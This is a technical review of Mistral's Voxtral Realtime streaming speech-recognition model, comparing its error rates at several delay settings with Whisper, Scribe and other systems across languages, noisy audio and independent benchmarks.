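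If the text runs about a second behind, the last two or three words are missing when the speaker stops. An agent that reads the transcript at that point might receive "Cancel my order but keep the subscription" as "Cancel my order but". Waiting for the final transcript avoids this, and the drop from 9.6% to 5.3% shows how much waiting helps.

A lower setting shortens the wait but adds errors, and the errors rise faster as the setting drops. In Zheng's tests, going from 480 to 240 milliseconds cut the wait by 0.24 seconds and increased errors by 15%. Going from 240 to 80 cut it by only another 0.16 seconds and increased errors by a further 32%. The 240 setting may suit an agent that asks simple questions, but the 80 setting is hard to recommend unless someone retrains the model as Zheng did.

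By June, Scribe v2 Realtime and Ink-2 were better choices for an English-speaking agent that can use any provider, and Ink-2 cost only $4 per 1,000 minutes. Voxtral Realtime makes more sense when audio has to stay on a company's own servers or when developers want to modify the model.

Its successor, Voxtral Transcribe Realtime 3, keeps the adjustable delay and no longer needs a separate program to detect the end of a turn. Mistral says each turn with the full Voxtral 3 agent takes less than a second, because the agent starts reasoning and speaking before the earlier steps are complete. That figure covers the whole conversation system, so it doesn't measure how soon any single word appears.

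### Live captions

Captioning software doesn't have to decide when to answer, so a delay of a second or more matters less. Voxtral Realtime also doesn't change words after showing them, so viewers don't have to reread corrected text.

Mistral recommends a delay setting of 2.4 seconds for subtitles. Zheng didn't test that setting, but if the median delay exceeds it by the same 0.69 seconds, words would appear about 3.1 seconds after the speaker finishes them. A broadcaster can hide this lag by delaying the picture by the same amount, but at a live lecture the captions would sometimes trail the speaker by a whole sentence.

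The default may be enough for an English lecture. In Zheng's tests, the 960-millisecond setting delayed captions by almost another half second and lowered the error rate from 8.31% to 7.77%. At 150 words a minute, the lower rate prevents less than one error per minute.

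## How accurate Voxtral Realtime is at each delay, by language and recording

At its default delay of 480 milliseconds, Voxtral Realtime makes about as many errors as Whisper in English. In most of its other languages, it makes more errors than Whisper and needs a longer delay to match it.

Mistral's technical report, *Voxtral Realtime*, gives average error rates at four delays:

| System | Delay | Short English | Long English | FLEURS | Common Voice |
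|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Voxtral Realtime** | 240 ms | 9.95% | 9.29% | 10.80% | 19.22% |
| | 480 ms | 8.47% | 7.73% | 8.72% | 15.24% |
| | 960 ms | 7.94% | 7.13% | 7.70% | 11.99% |
| | 2,400 ms | 7.72% | 6.93% | 6.73% | 10.47% |
| Whisper | Batch | 8.39% | 7.97% | 8.23% | 14.25% |
| Scribe v2 Realtime | Not stated | 7.33% | 7.43% | 8.34% | 20.85% |
| GPT-4o mini Transcribe | Not stated | 7.93% | 7.97% | 7.95% | 12.85% |
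| Nemotron Streaming | 560 ms | 9.59% | 14.29% | – | – |
| | 1,120 ms | 9.41% | 13.02% | – | – |
| Kyutai, 1 billion parameters | 500 ms | 12.26% | 13.83% | – | – |
| Kyutai, 2.6 billion parameters | 2,500 ms | 8.11% | 7.72% | – | – |

The English columns average over test sets. The other two columns average over languages, so they leave out Kyutai's models and Nemotron Streaming, an open, English-only model from NVIDIA.

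Increasing the delay from 240 to 480 milliseconds removes 15 to 21% of the errors in every column. After that, English improves slowly. Increasing the delay from 960 to 2,400 milliseconds removes 3% of the remaining errors in English and 13% on FLEURS and Common Voice. The longest delay is therefore mainly useful for languages other than English.

### Is it "on par" with Whisper?

Mistral describes the model's performance at 480 milliseconds as "on par with Whisper". The averages support this. Voxtral Realtime is 0.24 points better on long English recordings, 0.08 worse on short ones and 0.49 worse on FLEURS. But the FLEURS scores for individual languages look quite different:

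| FLEURS | 240 ms | 480 ms | 960 ms | 2,400 ms | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Italian | 4.41% | 3.27% | 2.46% | 2.37% | 2.71% |
| Spanish | 4.59% | 3.31% | 2.98% | 2.71% | 2.81% |
| English | 5.91% | 4.90% | 4.34% | 4.05% | 4.00% |
| Portuguese | 7.51% | 5.03% | 4.57% | 3.93% | 3.90% |
| Russian | 7.87% | 6.02% | 5.56% | 5.41% | 5.13% |
| German | 8.15% | 6.19% | 4.87% | 4.15% | 5.46% |
| French | 8.00% | 6.42% | 5.68% | 5.23% | 5.55% |
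| Dutch | 9.23% | 7.07% | 6.76% | 5.91% | 5.87% |
| Japanese | 15.17% | 9.59% | 6.80% | 5.50% | 4.97% |
| Chinese | 13.84% | 10.45% | 8.99% | 8.48% | 7.94% |
| Hindi | 14.26% | 12.88% | 11.82% | 10.73% | 28.87% |
| Korean | 17.56% | 15.74% | 14.90% | 14.30% | 14.30% |
| Arabic | 23.95% | 22.53% | 20.32% | 14.71% | 15.44% |

At a delay of 480 milliseconds, Voxtral Realtime makes fewer errors than Whisper in Hindi and more in the other twelve languages. Its lead in Hindi is large enough to bring the two models' overall averages close together. Across the other twelve languages, Whisper's average error rate is 6.51% and Voxtral Realtime's is 8.38%, which is 29% higher. In Japanese, Voxtral Realtime makes almost twice as many errors as Whisper.

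Mistral also says the model surpasses Whisper on FLEURS at 960 milliseconds. That is true of the average over all thirteen languages, but it again depends on Hindi. Voxtral Realtime also leads in German and Italian at that delay, but it averages 7.35% over the twelve languages other than Hindi. Excluding Hindi, it moves slightly ahead of Whisper only at 2,400 milliseconds, where it averages 6.40%.

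"On par" is therefore fair for English but overstates Voxtral Realtime's accuracy in most of the other languages. In Hindi, however, Voxtral Realtime makes less than half as many errors as Whisper, even at a delay of 240 milliseconds.

### Is it as accurate as the batch model?

Mistral compared its open model, Voxtral Realtime, with its own batch model, Mini Transcribe V2. Mistral AI's launch post, *Voxtral Transcribe 2*, says that Voxtral Realtime "matches" V2 at a delay of 2.4 seconds and stays "within 1-2% word error rate" at 480 milliseconds. The technical report makes a more cautious claim about the 2.4-second delay, putting the model "within 1%" of V2.

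That 1% must mean one percentage point, because on FLEURS Voxtral Realtime scores 6.73% at 2,400 milliseconds and V2 scores 5.90%. The gap is 0.83 points, or 14% more errors. On Common Voice, it is 2.4 points, or 30% more errors. "Matches" describes the English results well, since Voxtral Realtime makes 6% more errors than V2 on short recordings and slightly fewer on long ones. It's also accurate for Spanish and Italian on FLEURS, where the two models are within 0.2 points of each other.

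The claim about 480 milliseconds also holds for English, where the gap is 1.2 points on short recordings and 0.6 on long ones. It doesn't hold for the FLEURS average, where the gap is 2.8 points, or 2.2 over the ten languages that the launch chart probably averaged. On FLEURS, only English, Spanish, Italian, Portuguese and Russian are within two points of V2, and Arabic is nine points behind.

### Audiobooks, phone calls and noise

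The English averages cover ten sets of short recordings and four sets of longer ones:

| Test set | Contents | 240 ms | 480 ms | 960 ms | 2,400 ms | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LibriSpeech clean | Audiobooks | 2.49% | 2.08% | 1.96% | 1.82% | 1.84% |
| LibriSpeech other | Harder audiobooks | 7.15% | 5.54% | 4.59% | 4.03% | 3.66% |
| GigaSpeech | Audiobooks, podcasts, YouTube | 12.10% | 11.05% | 10.51% | 10.60% | 11.60% |
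| VoxPopuli | European Parliament | 10.52% | 7.87% | 7.23% | 7.06% | 9.58% |
| Switchboard | Phone calls | 13.26% | 11.90% | 11.44% | 11.55% | 13.14% |
| CallHome | Phone calls | 14.66% | 13.59% | 13.34% | 13.44% | 14.58% |
| CHiME-4 | Speech in noisy places | 18.07% | 15.00% | 13.17% | 12.18% | 10.88% |
| SPGISpeech | Financial meetings | 3.31% | 1.96% | 2.36% | 2.11% | 3.15% |
| TED-LIUM | TED talks | 4.53% | 3.96% | 3.55% | 3.57% | 3.83% |
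| Earnings-22 | Investor calls | 13.39% | 11.71% | 11.24% | 10.80% | 11.63% |
| Meanwhile (long) | Set from the Whisper paper | 5.76% | 5.05% | 4.14% | 4.03% | 5.80% |
| Earnings-21 (long) | Investor calls | 12.56% | 10.46% | 9.86% | 9.52% | 9.88% |
| Earnings-22 (long) | Investor calls | 14.84% | 12.46% | 11.63% | 11.31% | 13.07% |
| TED-LIUM (long) | TED talks | 4.00% | 2.94% | 2.86% | 2.86% | 3.11% |

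Noise is Voxtral Realtime's main weakness. On the noisy CHiME-4 recordings, it makes 38% more errors than Whisper at the default delay and 12% more at the longest. Raising the delay from 240 to 2,400 milliseconds lowers its error rate there by 5.9 points, more than on any other English set. Without CHiME-4, it would beat Whisper on short English recordings at the default delay, with an average error rate of 7.74% against 8.11%.

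The other open streaming models do even worse on noisy recordings. At the delays in the main table, Nemotron Streaming scored 17 to 19% on CHiME-4, and Kyutai's two models scored 16.75% and 28.84%. Scribe v2 Realtime scored 11.59%, so a live service can come close to Whisper on these recordings. For captions on a factory floor or in a busy station, the difference between 15% and 11.59% could matter more than any difference in the averages.

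CallHome, a set of telephone calls, has a high error rate at every delay, and making the delay ten times as long lowers it by only 1.2 points. On SPGISpeech, the error rate rises slightly when the delay increases from 480 to 960 milliseconds, which suggests that differences of a few tenths of a point on one test set mean little.

### Which languages lose most at short delays

Common Voice is harder for the model than FLEURS:

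| Common Voice | 240 ms | 480 ms | 960 ms | 2,400 ms | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 9.05% | 6.05% | 5.12% | 4.56% | 5.66% |
| Italian | 10.62% | 7.80% | 6.05% | 4.96% | 6.81% |
| German | 11.13% | 8.70% | 6.85% | 5.66% | 6.25% |
| Dutch | 11.86% | 8.97% | 6.36% | 5.18% | 5.83% |
| Russian | 13.90% | 11.03% | 8.65% | 7.64% | 6.76% |
| Portuguese | 15.27% | 11.25% | 8.00% | 7.22% | 7.17% |
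| French | 14.51% | 11.51% | 9.80% | 9.05% | 11.33% |
| English | 19.63% | 15.18% | 12.49% | 10.51% | 22.91% |
| Hindi | 20.05% | 17.22% | 15.04% | 13.19% | 46.75% |
| Japanese | 27.25% | 20.87% | 16.77% | 15.45% | 15.80% |
| Korean | 33.47% | 31.37% | 27.24% | 25.26% | 20.86% |
| Chinese | 43.93% | 32.92% | 21.51% | 17.00% | 14.88% |
| Arabic (not in the average) | 55.10% | 48.64% | 48.68% | 50.35% | 50.58% |

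A short delay reduces accuracy most in Chinese, where the character error rate falls from 43.93% at 240 milliseconds to 17.00% at 2,400. The Spanish word error rate also halves, but only from 9.05% to 4.56%. At 240 milliseconds, a Spanish transcript might still be usable, while a Chinese one has more than two wrong characters in five. On FLEURS, a longer delay helps Japanese most, cutting its error rate by almost two-thirds.

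Mistral doesn't explain why Chinese and Japanese need more time than Spanish.

Mistral left Arabic out of the Common Voice average "for fairness" because every system had an error rate above 45% in that language. Including it would narrow Whisper's lead over Voxtral Realtime at 480 milliseconds from 1.0 to 0.8 points, because Whisper did even worse in Arabic. But Voxtral Realtime still got about half of the Arabic words wrong, which its average of 15.24% doesn't reflect.

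Whisper's English error rate of 22.91% is also strange, because it is four times its Spanish rate even though Whisper was trained mostly on English recordings. Without English and Hindi, Whisper averages 10.1% on Common Voice and Voxtral Realtime averages 15.0% at the default delay, so Whisper's lead in most languages is wider here than on FLEURS.

### Against other live models

Voxtral Realtime is more accurate than the open streaming models that Mistral tested. At a delay of 480 milliseconds, it made 46% fewer errors on long English recordings than Nemotron Streaming at 560 milliseconds. On FLEURS in French, its word error rate was 6.42%, compared with 16.31% for Kyutai's smaller model at nearly the same delay.

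It is harder to say whether Voxtral Realtime is more accurate than Scribe v2 Realtime. Mistral calls the two "competitive" at a delay of 480 milliseconds, but on short English recordings, Scribe has the lower error rate even when Voxtral Realtime runs at a delay of 2.4 seconds. Scribe also did better in Artificial Analysis' English streaming test.

In other languages, how Voxtral Realtime compares with Scribe depends on the test collection. On FLEURS, Voxtral Realtime has a lower average error rate at 960 milliseconds because its leads in Chinese and Japanese outweigh its losses elsewhere, but it beats Scribe in only five of the 13 languages: Spanish, Hindi, Japanese, Russian and Chinese. On Common Voice, it beats Scribe in eleven of twelve languages, even at 480 milliseconds. In German, for example, Scribe's error rate is 4.31% on FLEURS and 16.60% on Common Voice, while Voxtral Realtime's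 is 6.19% and 8.70% at its default delay.

Mistral ran these tests itself and doesn't say why Scribe does so much worse on Common Voice. Someone choosing between the two for German would learn more from testing both on an hour of their own recordings than from either average.

### The Open ASR Leaderboard

Mistral used seven of the eight English test sets on the Open ASR Leaderboard, leaving out the AMI meetings. According to *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), developers submit an evaluation script with their own scores, and the organisers rerun the script before they publish a result. The scripts are public, and the leaderboard normalizes every model's text with rules close to Whisper's. Sanchit Gandhi, who co-wrote the paper, later moved to Mistral and worked on Voxtral Realtime.

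Voxtral Realtime has an average error rate of 7.7% on the leaderboard, according to Codesota, a site that collects benchmark results. By Codesota's own count, the model ranks 40th of 52. The site marks none of its figures for the model as verified, but they look credible because they are within 0.7 points of Mistral's results at 480 milliseconds on all six test sets where the two can be compared. The close match also suggests that the leaderboard used that delay, which is the default. The error rate was highest on the meetings, at 17.1%.

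In the leaderboard's results from March 2026, 7.7% would fall between two versions of Whisper:

| Model | Average WER |
|---|---|
| Cohere Labs Transcribe | 5.42% |
| Scribe v2 | 5.83% |
| Voxtral Small (2025) | 6.62% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 7.44% |
| **Voxtral Realtime, according to Codesota** | **7.7%** |
| Whisper large-v3 Turbo | 7.83% |

This supports Mistral's claim of parity with Whisper in English. It also shows how far Whisper has fallen behind, since at least 35 of the 86 models on the leaderboard in March had error rates below 7.7%. The leaders in this table transcribe finished recordings, so a low place for a streaming model isn't surprising.

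The 8.31% that Zheng measured on the same eight sets is higher, probably in large part because of the private normalizer.

### A rival's test at 160 milliseconds

In *Confucius4-R2T2*, Huang, He and colleagues (2026) describe a competing model that, like Voxtral Realtime, never changes text after writing it. Most of them work at the Chinese company NetEase Youdao. They compared the two models on eight English and five Chinese test sets, with Voxtral Realtime at a delay of 160 milliseconds. Voxtral Realtime's error rate averaged 10.7% in English and 33.2% in Chinese, against 6.3% and 6.6% for their model in its faster mode. On Chinese meetings, Voxtral Realtime's character error rate reached 66.50%.

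The comparison puts Voxtral Realtime at a disadvantage. Its delay was set to 160 milliseconds, a third of the default. The rival model receives new audio every 160 milliseconds, but it can wait through several pieces before it writes an uncertain word, so its delay can be longer. Huang and colleagues also trained their model further on 1,500 hours of Chinese and English, the two languages in this comparison.

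Even so, their test agrees with Mistral's tables about Chinese. Anyone who needs live Chinese transcripts should avoid Voxtral Realtime's shortest settings.

### The Iberian benchmark

The worst published average for the model comes from López, Gómez and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Automatic Speech Recognition Tools for Iberian Languages*. They tested eleven systems on 85 hours of Basque, Catalan, Galician, Portuguese, Spanish, German and Turkish. At its default delay, Voxtral Realtime had a macro-average WER of 48.47% and came eighth:

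| System | Macro-average WER | Speed (times real time) |
|---|---|---|
| Scribe v2 | 6.45% | 8.0 |
| SeamlessM4T v2 Large | 8.12% | 11.1 |
| Omnilingual ASR LLM 1B | 16.64% | 8.3 |
| Whisper large-v3 | 19.34% | 11.5 |
| Omnilingual ASR CTC 1B | 21.46% | 103.7 |
| Voxtral Mini (2025) | 23.32% | 12.5 |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | 39.89% | 10.0 |
| **Voxtral Realtime** | **48.47%** | **1.4** |
| Parakeet TDT 0.6B v3 | 51.85% | 151.7 |
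| Phi-4 Multimodal | 56.31% | 6.3 |
| Canary 1B v2 | 62.05% | 20.1 |

Voxtral Realtime doesn't support Basque, Catalan, Galician or Turkish, which are four of the seven languages in its average. López and colleagues attribute the high error rates at the bottom of the table largely to gaps in language coverage. They show the scores for individual languages only in a chart, but if Voxtral Realtime's error rate averaged 10% in German, Spanish and Portuguese, it would have to average 77% in the other four to produce its overall average.

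The older Voxtral Mini made less than half as many errors, although it officially covers fewer languages. Its encoder came from Whisper, which supports 99 languages, and may have retained some ability to process languages outside the official list. For Catalan or Basque, Scribe v2 is a much better choice than either Mistral model.

The recordings also differ by language. The Spanish ones are media clips from YouTube, the Portuguese ones are Brazilian audiobooks, and the German ones are sentences from Common Voice. López and colleagues therefore warn against comparing results across languages. They also can't rule out that some models were trained on the test recordings, and note that a label such as "Portuguese" can hide differences between dialects.

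López and colleagues measured the speed of 1.4 times real time on a single Nvidia RTX 3090, a consumer graphics card with 24 GB of memory. At that rate, the card could keep up with one live speaker but not two. They processed one recording at a time and didn't tune the software for each model, which they say may have put some designs at a disadvantage. The leaderboard's figure of 93.3 times real time comes from a data-centre GPU that could process up to 64 recordings at once.

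### Whispering, mixed languages and numbers

Mistral's tests cover clean and noisy rooms, telephone lines and 13 languages, but not whispering or switching between languages. *Beyond Word Error Rate* (Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues, 2026), a study of live dictation, found that systems with similar error rates on ordinary speech can differ greatly in such conditions. It tested eleven streaming systems, but not Voxtral Realtime.

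One person read 106 English messages, 73 of them in a quiet room and 16 in a whisper. Because this was a single voice, Mansoor and colleagues repeated the whispering test with recordings of 107 people who had read the same passage both ways:

| System | One reader, quiet room | One reader, whispered | 107 speakers, normal | 107 speakers, whispered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Live-Transcribe | 7.3% | 8.8% | 1.3% | 2.1% |
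| Zoom Scribe | 7.4% | 34.7% | 0.9% | 25.0% |
| AssemblyAI Universal-3.6 Pro | 8.2% | 30.5% | 1.2% | 8.1% |
| Whisper large-v3 | 8.3% | 10.1% | 1.5% | 11.5% |

In the quiet room, Zoom Scribe and GPT-Live-Transcribe looked equally good. When the reader whispered, Zoom left out 28% of the words and GPT-Live only 1%. There were too few whispered messages to determine the exact size of the gap, but Zoom also left out many more words than GPT-Live in the larger group.

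Sometimes the software around the model causes the loss in accuracy. When Mansoor and colleagues used a program to remove apparent silence before passing the audio to Whisper, the error rate on the whispered messages rose from 10.1% to 51.4%. antirez's version of Voxtral Realtime also removes silence from microphone input, so anyone who uses it in a shared office should check whether it removes quiet speech too.

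Speech recognition systems also failed when recordings switched languages. Mansoor and colleagues joined English clips to clips in other languages and set the systems to English only. Gemini, Deepgram and Whisper lost the non-English part in 86 to 99% of the recordings. With both languages selected, they still lost it in 33 to 46%. Voxtral Realtime supports 13 languages, but FLEURS and Common Voice test them one at a time, so good scores in French and English don't guarantee a good transcript of a conversation that switches between them.

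Normalization can also hide formatting errors that a user would have to fix by hand, such as spelled-out numbers in a dictated invoice. Qwen3-ASR spelled out 68% of the numbers that should have been digits, and GPT-Live-Transcribe spelled out 45%.
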